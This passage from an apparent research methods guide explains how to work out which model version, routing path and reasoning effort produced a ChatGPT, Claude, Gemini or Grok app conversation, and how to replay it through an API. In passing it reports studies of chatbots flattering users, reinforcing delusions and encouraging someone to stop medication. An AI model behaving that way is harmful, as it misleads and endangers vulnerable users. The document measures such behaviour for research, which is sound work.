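OpenAI still used the name Auto after that change. The 6 July 2026 entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* introduces GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the fallback for people who had reached their limit for GPT-5.5 Instant or Auto. The fallback did not appear in the model picker, and the entry says the update did not affect the API. People could therefore get replies from a model they couldn't select in the app, and programmers may not have been able to request it through the API.

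In August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would give both the instant and the reasoning answers on the Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how much it reasoned. For many conversations on these plans, the main unknown then became the reasoning effort rather than the model.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to more than one version of the model. OpenAI said it had tuned one version for everyday chat and would offer it only in Chat, the ordinary conversation part of ChatGPT. Two other parts of the product, Work (for longer tasks) and Codex (for programming), kept a different version under the same name. A programmer who requests GPT-5.6 Sol from the API therefore can't assume it is the version used in Chat.

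In July, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that people on Free and Go could use GPT-5.6 Terra in Work and Codex, while their regular chats stayed on an older default model. The label "Free ChatGPT, July 2026" could therefore refer to either model. In August, OpenAI began moving Free and Go users' regular chats to GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in that family, and added a Think button for harder questions.

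According to its release notes, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users worldwide from Instant to Thinking on 14 September. GPT-6 reached Chat on 7 October. Paid plans received GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go were to receive GPT-6 Luna the next day. Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, also reported that the release covered every plan, but which GPT-6 model users got depended on their plan.

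### Whether Auto still exists

OpenAI's main help page about ChatGPT models, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, no longer lists Auto as a choice. In early December 2026, it listed Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. ChatGPT still selects automatically in some cases, depending on the plan.

On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the picker still shows Instant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that users control this with a setting called Higher intelligence. GPT-6 Sol gives answers both with and without added reasoning, so the setting probably changes the reasoning effort rather than the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says that administrators on those plans may have their own controls for automatic routing. Ordinary members may not know how these are set.

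| Plan | Model in ordinary chat, late 2026 | Automatic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's pages disagree) | Ended in December 2025; users can press Think |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6.2 where it has arrived | Ended in September 2026 |
| Pro | As for Plus, with GPT-6 Astra behind the GPT-6 Pro option | Ended in September 2026 |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra behind the GPT-6 Pro option | Possible while Instant is selected |
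| Enterprise and Edu | Depends on the workspace | May depend on an administrator |

OpenAI's release note and help page conflict on which model free users got. The October release note lists GPT-6 Luna, but the help page, updated in early December, repeatedly lists GPT-5.6 Luna. The help page may contain old text, since it also describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming" the default, which happened in August. Or OpenAI may have delayed or reversed the switch to GPT-6 Luna. Someone replaying a free conversation from that autumn should consider both models unless the conversation has a model label.

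GPT-6.2 is reaching paid users' accounts gradually. OpenAI says the newer model picker has an option called Latest, which uses GPT-6.2, while the older picker lists GPT-6 instead. Two Plus subscribers who sent the same prompt on the same day, without changing any settings, could therefore have received answers from different models.

#### Switching for safety

According to the September release note, ChatGPT no longer switches models automatically, though it can still do so for safety purposes. The note doesn't specify what triggers a safety switch or which model takes over, and it doesn't describe a way to turn this off.

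Model switching matters most to researchers studying distress, delusion or dependence on chatbots. By October 2025, OpenAI had begun to treat such conversations separately. Willison describes a document from that month that added tests for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. If similar signs trigger a switch, a conversation may start on the model the user selected and move to another as the content becomes more alarming. Replaying the whole transcript on the selected model would then misrepresent the part the researcher cares about most.

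#### Switching at a limit

Fallbacks now seem to affect paying customers more than free ones. Free and Go users have had unlimited text chats since August, subject to safeguards against abuse. On plans that limit reasoning, OpenAI says ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" once the user reaches the limit. It also says that users on the $200 Pro plan who reach the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. That is an older, smaller model at a lower setting, and a heavy user could be switched to it partway through a conversation.

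### Claude, Gemini and Grok

The labels in other apps correspond to API models in different ways. Wang and colleagues had to find an API counterpart for each system they tested in the spring of 2026, and their choices show the contrast:

| Choice in the app | API model the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | claude-sonnet-4-6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | claude-opus-4-6 |
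| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | gemini-3-flash-preview, low thinking level |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | gemini-3-flash-preview, high thinking level |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | gpt-5.3-chat-latest |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 |

Claude's app showed the model family and version number, which made the API name easy to find. The researchers treated Gemini's Fast and Thinking as one model at two levels of reasoning, so switching between them in the API meant changing the reasoning setting, not the model. ChatGPT's Instant and Thinking were two models with different version numbers.

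The Grok app's Expert mode, which Scarso and colleagues tested, is harder to match to a specific model. Its label describes a level of service, and the company can change the model behind it.

Even when the picker shows a precise model name, what happens at a usage limit depends on the company's rule for the user's plan. Anyone testing Claude, Gemini or Grok should look up that rule on the day of the test and keep a copy, because companies rewrite their help pages without leaving the old text online.

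### Identifying the model in practice

In a new test, the researcher can prevent much of the uncertainty before sending the first message:

1. **Record the product, plan and date.** "ChatGPT" is too vague, since Chat, Work and Codex can use different models. Voice is different again. Its GPT-Live models answer aloud within an ordinary chat, so a written transcript may contain their replies.
2. **Choose a numbered model where the app offers one.** In ChatGPT, Latest moves to each new model, while a conversation set to GPT-5.6 Sol stays there. This works only while the model remains available. In November 2026, Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI was preparing to withdraw it.
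3. **Turn off automatic reasoning.** On ChatGPT Business, this means the Higher intelligence setting. On Enterprise, it may mean asking the administrator.
4. **Stay below the limits.** Log the time and number of messages, and stop at any notice that an allowance has run out. Replies after the notice belong in a separate group.
5. **Save what the app displays.** Take a screenshot of the picker at the beginning and end of each session, and keep any model label attached to an individual reply.

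For an old conversation, the best starting point is a label or data field attached to each reply. If the app lets users download their data, the download may include a model field. It is worth checking every reply because the model can change partway through. The investigator can then compare the model names with the release notes for that date and with the user's plan at the time, which billing records can establish more reliably than the user's memory.

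Every one of these sources has gaps:

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model picker | The option selected at that moment | Fallbacks, safety switches and reasoning added automatically |
| Label on a reply | The model or mode the app reports for that reply | The exact snapshot, and possibly a hidden switch |
| Model field in exported data | A name for each reply, where the company includes one | The reasoning effort; the name may be internal, with no API equivalent |
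| Release notes and help pages | What the company intended for each plan | Gradual rollouts, A/B tests, errors and text that the company has since replaced |
| Billing record | The plan on a given date | Allowance already used, and settings chosen by an administrator |

The picker is especially easy to misread in an old conversation, because it may show the model that would answer the next message instead of the one that answered earlier messages. When OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, its release notes said that existing GPT-4.5 conversations could continue with GPT-5.5. Someone who reopened one of those conversations in July and copied down the model offered would have recorded the wrong model for the earlier replies.

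If you ask a chatbot which model it is, its answer is weak evidence. The chatbot generates that answer the same way as any other text, and the name may come from its training data or the system message.

Response time can help a little more, since reasoning usually slows the answer. But in ChatGPT, GPT-6 can start writing its answer while still reasoning, so a reply that begins immediately may still involve a lot of reasoning. The time until the reply ends is a better clue, though a long answer or a busy server can also delay it.

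If these sources leave two candidates, the investigator should replay the conversation on both. The uncertainty matters little if the results are similar, but if they differ, the investigator should report both and say that which model answered could not be determined from the records.

### When an app mixes models

Researchers often want to know how common a behaviour is across many conversations, and then they need to know how the app divided the messages between models. Suppose that some behaviour appears in 20% of an app's fast answers and 5% of its reasoning answers, and that 30% of messages go to the reasoning model. (These figures are invented.)

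Out of 1,000 messages, 700 get fast answers, and 140 of those show the behaviour. The other 300 get reasoning answers, and 15 of those show it. The app's overall rate is 155 in 1,000, or 15.5%. More generally, if *r* is the share of messages that go to the reasoning model, and *f* and *g* are the rates in fast and reasoning answers, then:

app rate = (1 − *r*) × *f* + *r* × *g*

If the reasoning model would also show the behaviour 5% of the time on the other 700 messages, a replay on that model alone would give 5%, less than a third of the app's rate, even if every other setting matched.

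The GPT-5 router took account of complexity and conversation type, and either could affect how likely a prompt is to cause the behaviour. Because routers do not choose at random, sending a random 70% of the prompts to the fast model and the rest to the reasoning model would not reproduce the app's routing.

To see the effect, suppose that the 300 messages sent for reasoning are hard ones, on which the fast model would show the behaviour 40% of the time. The reasoning model shows it 5% of the time on every kind of message. The app's rate is still 15.5%, because the fast model never sees the hard messages. In the random replay, the numbers change:

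| Messages | Model in the random replay | Number | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fast | 490 | 20% | 98 |
| Easy | Reasoning | 210 | 5% | 10.5 |
| Hard | Fast | 210 | 40% | 84 |
| Hard | Reasoning | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |
| All | | 1,000 | 19.7% | 197 |

The replay uses the right two models in the right proportions but still overestimates the rate by more than a quarter. It sends the fast model 210 hard messages that the app would have sent to the reasoning model, which adds 73.5 cases. It also sends the reasoning model 210 easy messages that the app would have sent to the fast model, but this removes only 31.5 cases.

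An accurate replay has to send each message to the model that answered it in the app. If no labels show which model that was, a researcher can run every message through both models several times and estimate a rate for each message under each model. Adding up the lower rates gives a minimum for the app, and adding up the higher rates gives a maximum. In the example these are 5% and 26%. The range is wide, but calculating it requires no assumption about how the router works. It does require assuming that no third model, such as a mini fallback, answered any of the messages.

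The average mix of models, say 70/30, doesn't reveal which one wrote a particular reply, such as one that encouraged someone to stop taking their medication.

### Checking for hidden routing

All these methods depend on what the app reveals, so Wang and colleagues also tried to guard against model switches that the app doesn't disclose. They opened five new anonymous accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. Accounts with the same company had the same visible settings, and every request came from the same network. The researchers rotated the five runs of each test among the accounts, so that one account receiving unusual treatment could not determine the whole result.

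They also sent at most 150 questions in any three-hour period and waited two hours after hitting a rate limit. They did this mainly to respect the companies' limits and avoid bot detection, but it should also have reduced the number of answers from fallback models.

The team also checked whether its main findings were sensitive to how a company might assign accounts or individual requests to models. If a company assigns each account its own version, results should differ between accounts but stay fairly steady within each one. If it chooses a version for each request, answers to repeated questions from a single account should vary more than the model's normal randomness would explain.

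Uneven results alone do not prove that routing is the cause. GPT 5.4 Thinking's erratic app scores on WinoGrande could come from a hidden switch to another model or from a temporary fault. The runs also rotated among accounts, so differences between runs could come from differences between accounts.

Similar results across accounts do not rule out routing either, since a company could treat all the test accounts alike. The five ChatGPT accounts were all new, on Enterprise and on the same network. A router that used any of those facts could have sent all five to the same model and a long-standing Plus subscriber to a different one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot exclude unobserved routing such as A/B tests.

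OpenAI does run such tests with new models. Its GPT-5 system card, published on release day, includes sycophancy figures from early A/B tests of gpt-5-main, GPT-5's fast model, on real ChatGPT traffic. Some users had therefore received replies from this model before OpenAI announced it, when the public API had no name for requesting it.

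## Matching the model version

A replay can use the right model name and still run on a different version from the one in the app conversation. OpenAI switches some API names to newer versions over time, and it sometimes changes the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. The behaviour under study may have changed between versions.

### Snapshots and aliases in practice

A dated snapshot should stay the same until OpenAI withdraws it, but OpenAI can point an alias to a new snapshot. The word "latest" usually marks an alias, but some aliases lack it. OpenAI's API *Changelog* records that on 13 January 2026 the company moved gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one. Programmers could still request the older version by its full dated name.

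Programmers could not go back this way with the chat aliases, which OpenAI offered to people who wanted to test the models used in ChatGPT. At first, each alias followed one generation of ChatGPT's fast model. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced chat-latest, which moves from one generation to the next. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing.

| Alias | Model it followed in ChatGPT | Updates after release | Shutdown date |
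|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | GPT-4o | Followed the app's GPT-4o, which had five major updates by May 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | GPT-5 Instant | None in the changelog | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5.1 Instant | None in the changelog | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | GPT-5.2 Instant | 10 February 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | GPT-5.3 Instant | 16 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
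| chat-latest | Newest chat model | 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026 | None announced |

The count for GPT-4o comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), which summarizes OpenAI's account of an update the company withdrew.

OpenAI's reference page for the current alias, *chat-latest*, lists no dated snapshot, only the alias itself. When OpenAI points the alias to a new version, outsiders lose access to the previous one. A paper that gives its model as "chat-latest, summer 2026" could mean any of three versions. OpenAI has also listed different context windows under this name, 128,000 tokens and, in *Chat Latest*, 400,000, so a long conversation that fits one version may not fit another.

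### What the chat aliases promise

OpenAI says gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT" (quoted by Kirgis and colleagues). It describes chat-latest in similar terms and adds that it will update the underlying snapshot regularly. It doesn't promise to warn programmers before each update, or to switch the alias to a new snapshot at the same moment as the app.

The promise also covers only the snapshot, not the app's other hidden layers. For example, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the app's router was active behind the API.

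Since August 2026 the alias has also covered fewer users. OpenAI first described chat-latest as the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. In August it changed this to the newest model for Plus and Pro, and in October it added Business and Enterprise. Free and Go users have a different model and no alias of their own. These are the nearest equivalents for conversations from late 2026:

| Conversation | Nearest API name | Main doubt |
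|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat on a paid plan | chat-latest | The alias may have moved since the conversation, and GPT-6.2 is reaching accounts at different times |
| Ordinary chat on Free or Go | gpt-6-luna or gpt-5.6-luna | OpenAI doesn't promise that either matches the version in the app |
| GPT-6 Pro option in chat | gpt-6-astra | Since October, the app can have several agents work on parts of a task at once |
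| Work or Codex | The model named in the picker, such as gpt-6.1-sol | The app adds its own tools and instructions |

The history of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that gpt-6-sol is the wrong choice for paid chat, even though the app uses the name "GPT-6 Sol". On 6 August, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and updated the chat-latest alias the same day. It still recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, as a separate choice, to programmers building products. So chat-latest probably pointed to the chat version, and gpt-5.6-sol to the version in Work and Codex.

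GPT-6's release dates follow the same pattern. OpenAI released gpt-6-sol in the API on 22 September, the day it reached Work and Codex, but didn't update chat-latest until 7 October, the day GPT-6 reached ordinary chat. OpenAI hasn't said whether the GPT-6 Sol behind chat-latest differs from gpt-6-sol, so researchers who can afford it should run both.

### OpenAI's statements about stability

OpenAI has long said that it keeps its API models fixed. Willison (2023) quotes its assurance that "The models are static there" and notes that this applied to the API but not ChatGPT. After a later price cut, people suspected that OpenAI had swapped its reasoning model o3 for a cheaper version. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said that the weights were the same and that the company would release a changed model under a new name, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception (Willison, 2025).

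An OpenAI employee gave a fuller account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in early February 2026. The author's name is unconfirmed, so Sanders's shorter statement is the safer one to cite. According to the post, OpenAI does not change the weights or behaviour of API models by time of day or in the months after release. It listed a few exceptions:

- Answers vary slightly because of how servers group requests and which hardware they use.
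- Bugs and outages can change behaviour, and heavy load can slow answers down.
- Aliases such as those ending in "latest" are meant to change.

The post said that in ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI might change a tool, update the system prompt, adjust the default thinking time or run an A/B test, and that its public logs do not include every small change. The author denied that OpenAI lowers quality at busy times or deliberately makes models worse after launch. In a later Hacker News discussion, another post from OpenAI said that the company sometimes updates a ChatGPT model without renaming it, so that users don't have to track small changes.

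OpenAI's records include both kinds of change. In the API, OpenAI fixed an image-processing bug in GPT-5.4 on 13 March 2026 and another in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 25 September. After the second fix, it advised programmers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Replaying a conversation that includes a photograph could therefore give a different result even if the model version stays the same. On 3 February, OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in the API and said the weights had not changed.

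In ChatGPT, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's default thinking time on 10 January 2026 and accidentally shortened the Extended setting too. It disclosed both changes in a *Model Release Notes* entry dated 4 February. On 22 January, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality through the system prompt. The changelog shows no update to gpt-5.2-chat-latest until 10 February, so before then the alias would have lacked the app's new personality instructions even if it pointed to the same snapshot as the app.

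Outsiders can't inspect the weights to verify these assurances, but they can check whether behaviour stays the same. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2024, when Jason Clinton said that Claude's model files never change after launch (quoted in Willison, 2024). Scarso and colleagues later got results consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave their pseudo-scientific claim a score of 15 in every API run in November 2025 and again in February 2026. But a single question with a numerical answer is a crude test, and it wouldn't detect a change in tone or in willingness to give medical advice.

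### The same API name, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change in the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest. Their simulated conversations follow the design of Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech, a co-author of the paper. Paech ran Spiral-Bench through the API in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, with GPT-5 as the grader. The team ran its own API conversations in early October and compared the two sets only on the fourteen opening messages they shared.

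In August, GPT-5's replies contained roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. An auditor testing this alias would have called the model dangerous in August and fairly safe in October.

GPT-4o's API results were roughly the same in both months. They should probably have shifted too if the reversal had come from the grader, the simulated user, or OpenRouter, the intermediary that carried the October requests.

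The size of the reversal is less certain, because both ratios rely on GPT-5's grades. When research assistants graded the October conversations, positive behaviour outweighed negative behaviour by about 2.6 to 1. With only fourteen conversations a month, a few unusual ones could also move the averages considerably.

An OpenAI update that began rolling out on 3 October 2025 fits the timing. It introduced a version of GPT-5 Instant trained to recognize distress, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. The last two count as positive behaviours in the study, so the update could have produced much of the change. But OpenAI announced it for ChatGPT users, and the changelog doesn't show when gpt-5-chat-latest switched to the new version, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

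Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou had already documented this kind of instability in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), which Kirgis et al. and Scarso et al. both cite.

### A change that appeared only on the web

Scarso and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which the app changed and the API did not. Between 27 October and 3 November 2025, they asked Grok 4 to rate their claim about ancestry and migration from 0 to 100. Its scores on the web ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. When they asked again between 8 and 11 November, the web scores ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, fell from 30.6 to 2.0.

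Through the API, Grok 4 averaged 24.8 both times, so the gap between the web and API averages grew from about 8 points to about 46 in roughly a week. Someone testing only the API would have missed the change in the web version.

xAI, the company that makes Grok, published no explanation. On 7 November its owner, Elon Musk, reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI and described an update to Grok's system prompts. Scarso and colleagues treat the change as an undocumented update to the web product. These first two rounds were exploratory and used fewer runs than the later ones, but a spread that wide is unlikely to disappear by chance.

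A new system prompt could explain the result, but so could a different model. When the team tested more versions through the API later in November, Grok 4 averaged 24.2, while the faster and cheaper Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 runs. The web's new average of 71 is much closer to Grok 4 Fast's score, as it would be if xAI had started sending web users to that model. The published data can't separate the two explanations, so it's unclear whether a replay should use Grok 4 with the new system prompt or Grok 4 Fast.

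### Choosing a version and checking that it holds

A researcher planning a new comparison can avoid most of these problems by controlling the timing. When the conversation is old, the researcher can use the same steps to find out how much of the original setup has already been lost.

1. **Date every app answer.** Record the time and time zone of each reply. One conversation can continue for weeks and cross several updates, so the date at the top is not enough.
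2. **Compare the dates with the company's logs.** For ChatGPT, this means the API changelog, the ChatGPT release notes and the model release notes. No single log is complete. The model release notes, for example, have no entries for the chat-latest updates of 5 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Save a copy of each page.
3. **Choose the nearest version still available.** If the chat alias has not moved since the conversation, use it. If it has, look for a dated snapshot from the same generation and say that it is a substitute. For a GPT-5.5 Instant answer from 20 July 2026, the right version was behind chat-latest until 6 August. Today the closest name is gpt-5.5, the general API model, which OpenAI listed separately from the one in ChatGPT.
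4. **Replay within hours.** Wang and colleagues' software kept the two sides seconds apart, and someone working by hand can at least finish both on the same day. Check the logs again a few weeks later, because companies sometimes disclose changes late.
5. **Repeat a fixed set of prompts.** Send the same twenty or so prompts at the start and end of the study, several times each, in the app and through the API. Include a dated snapshot as a control. If only the alias's answers shift, the version behind it has probably changed. If the snapshot's answers shift too, first suspect the testing software, the grader or a temporary fault.

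A useful set of fixed prompts includes some close to the behaviour under study, especially ones the model could answer either way. Scarso and colleagues' two control statements alone would have missed the change to Grok, because the scores shifted only on the contested claim. The section "Testing and reporting a replay" explains how large a shift must be to count as evidence.

### When old versions disappear

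Even a dated snapshot works only until the company shuts it down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, including the chat aliases. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

A model often leaves the app and the API at different times. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but would keep it in the API. Four days later, OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias meant to match the app, leaving only the dated GPT-4o snapshots. GPT-5 Instant also left ChatGPT on 13 February, except on Enterprise, but its chat alias lasted until July, so researchers could still query the model for about five months after most people lost access.

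Nobody can now repeat Kirgis and colleagues' API tests under the original names, since OpenAI has shut down both aliases. More shutdowns are close:

| Snapshot | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 |

Programmers can check for these dates automatically. OpenAI's API returns a list of models, and some entries include a `shutdown_date` field. It makes sense to run this check before starting a study and to collect more answers than the first analysis needs, because it may be impossible to generate more after the model shuts down. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown by arranging it with its sales team.

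OpenAI also recommends a replacement for each model it withdraws, such as gpt-5.6-sol for gpt-5-chat-latest. These recommendations are meant to keep products running, and the replacement may lack the behaviour a researcher wants to study. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 always refused to rate Scarso and colleagues' claim on the web, but by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 gave it a score of 15 there without refusing. Through the API, GPT-5.1 Chat sometimes refused, while GPT-5.2 Chat never did. Replaying the earlier conversations on the newer models would have made the refusals look like flukes.

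### When the API never had the version

Some app versions have no public API name, so no API settings can reproduce them. At GPT-5's launch, OpenAI listed no API name for gpt-5-main-mini, the fallback for fast answers, and a version in an A/B test may not have one either. Other fallbacks are available through the API. For example, programmers could request GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking, as gpt-5.4-mini.

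If the app still offers the version, the best option is to test it there. The researcher can start a new chat, paste in the user's messages one at a time and repeat the whole conversation as often as time allows. The chatbot's replies will differ from the originals, so the user's later messages may no longer fit them. For a reply early in the conversation, testing in the app still gives better evidence than an API run on a different model.

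If the version is gone from the app as well, the researcher has to use a substitute. Sensible candidates are the snapshots released just before and just after the conversation and, as a fallback, the smaller models in the same family. Other saved app conversations from the same week can help the researcher choose among them. For example, a researcher with 30 such conversations can replay them all on each candidate, find the one whose replies are closest to the saved replies, and then use it to replay the disputed conversation.

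The missing version's behaviour may not fall between that of the versions before and after it. If the earlier version encouraged a delusion in 10% of runs and the later one in 20%, the missing version could have done so in 60%. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Testing the versions on either side would have missed the problem. The investigator should therefore name the substitute, explain the choice and report its results as those of a related model.

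## Matching the reasoning effort

Even with the right model version, a replay can differ from the app because the model reasons for more or less time before answering. In the API, the programmer sets the reasoning effort, usually by choosing a level such as "low" or "high". The apps have their own settings with their own names, and companies have changed the defaults in both.

### What the setting controls

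A reasoning model generates reasoning tokens before its visible answer, and sometimes between parts of it. It can use them to work through a calculation, compare options or check a draft. OpenAI says one response may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Its API hides the reasoning text but reports the number of tokens and charges for them.

Some models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 models and older Claude models, take a token budget that limits how much they reason. Newer models mostly take an effort level, which guides the model without fixing a number of tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* describes the level as a signal and not a strict budget. The level affects Claude's whole response, including how many tools the model calls. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes its levels as relative guidelines.

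With adaptive thinking, the model also decides for each request whether to reason at all, and the effort level affects that decision. At a low level, Claude may answer a simple question immediately but still reason about a hard one, though less than it would at a high level. Two messages sent at the same level can therefore get very different amounts of reasoning.

### API levels and app labels

The table compares the API's levels with the labels in the apps. The GPT-5.1 default comes from Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers. The Gemini levels and defaults come from the documentation of a third-party programming library on Docs.rs, so they are worth checking against Google's own guide.

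| Company | Levels in the API | API default | Labels in the app | API level behind each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts only some) | medium for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol; none for GPT-5.1 | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, depending on the plan; a Think button on Free and Go | OpenAI did not give one when it announced the labels |
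| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max (some older models lack the top levels) | medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5; high for other models with an effort setting | Wang and colleagues list only model names (spring 2026) | The API guide does not give one |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high (Gemini 3.1 Pro lacks minimal) | medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash; high for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fast and Thinking (spring 2026) | Wang and colleagues assumed low and high |

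ChatGPT's labels resemble the API's levels, but they may not produce the same amount of reasoning. When OpenAI introduced the current labels on 10 June 2026, it defined them only by the app's previous ones. Medium replaced Standard, High replaced Extended, and Extra High replaced Heavy. A conversation marked "Extended" in May and one marked "High" in late June therefore used the same setting. OpenAI removed a fourth earlier setting, Light, without replacing it.

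ChatGPT's Instant setting does not necessarily correspond to the API's "none" effort level, since GPT-5.1 Instant reasoned before some of its answers. Pro is also hard to match. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, the API lets programmers choose standard or pro mode separately from the effort level. Anyone replaying ChatGPT's Pro option should try pro mode as well as the highest effort levels.

Results from Gemini suggest that a plausible pairing of app modes with API reasoning levels can be wrong. Wang and colleagues paired Fast with low and Thinking with high. If those pairings were right and the modes differed in nothing else, switching from Fast to Thinking in the app should have changed scores about as much as switching from low to high in the API.

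On most of the nine benchmarks, the change in the app was within about two points of the change in the API. But the sycophancy score rose by 12.0 points in the app and 0.8 in the API, and the score on specialist facts rose by 8.2 and 0.1. Fast may have used less reasoning than the API's low level, perhaps "minimal", which the team did not test. The two modes may also have had different system messages.

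### Leaving the field out

A request without an effort field runs at the company's default level, so changing only the model's name can change the reasoning effort. GPT-5 defaulted to medium, GPT-5.1 to no reasoning, and GPT-5.5 to medium again. A study that compared these three models at their defaults could not have separated the effect of a new version from the effect of reasoning.

The other companies have made similar changes. Anthropic warns programmers that a request with no effort field runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. Google's default fell from high on Gemini 3 Flash Preview to medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

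Choosing the same effort level for every version helps, but what a level means can change between versions. According to Anthropic, medium effort on Claude Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 uses another calibration. If the version used in the app conversation is no longer available, its effort level may be wrong for the substitute.

An intermediary can also change the reasoning effort before the request reaches the model. Vercel runs a gateway to many companies' models. On Gemini 3 models, its shared effort setting keeps low but changes every other level to high, so a programmer who asks for medium gets high. A researcher can avoid this by sending the replay through the model maker's own API.

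### When an app's default changes

An app can change how much a model reasons without changing the model's name. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users choose how long GPT-5 would think. Plus subscribers had been getting the longer setting, Extended, but the new default was Standard, so those who didn't change it got less reasoning from that day on. The control was at first available only on the website, and a choice made there did not carry over to the phone apps, so the amount of reasoning can depend on the device as well as the date.

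OpenAI changed the thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking several times within a month. After cutting both Standard and Extended in January 2026, it shortened Standard again on 3 February. The next day it restored Extended but left Standard at its new length. "Standard" therefore referred to three different settings between early January and early February. OpenAI says it adjusts these defaults periodically, based on ongoing experiments.

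The default effort can also differ between one company's products. According to the how-to site All Things How, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began using xhigh by default when Claude Opus 4.7 came out. The API's default for the same model was high.

### Effects on test scores

Wang and colleagues examined whether changing the reasoning effort could explain the gap between apps and APIs. They tested four models through the API at three settings each, on two benchmarks where they had found significant gaps. The settings were low, medium and high for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens for the two Claude models. They ran each combination three times.

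The table gives average scores in percent. The "off" column averages the team's separate tests of sampling settings, which it ran with reasoning off. The team calculated the ranges from unrounded scores, using only the three settings with reasoning on.

| Model | Benchmark | Off | Low or 1,024 | Medium or 4,096 | High or 16,384 | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | HellaSwag | 86.4 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 2.2 |
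| GPT 5.4 | BBQ | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HellaSwag | 95.5 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BBQ | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HellaSwag | 92.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBQ | 88.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HellaSwag | 96.5 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BBQ | 95.3 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 0.7 |

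Of the eight comparisons between levels, only GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001), and it remains significant after correcting for eight tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a wider range on HellaSwag, but its scores also varied considerably between runs at the same setting, so chance could explain the range. The HellaSwag set had only 93 questions, so 4.2 points is about four questions.

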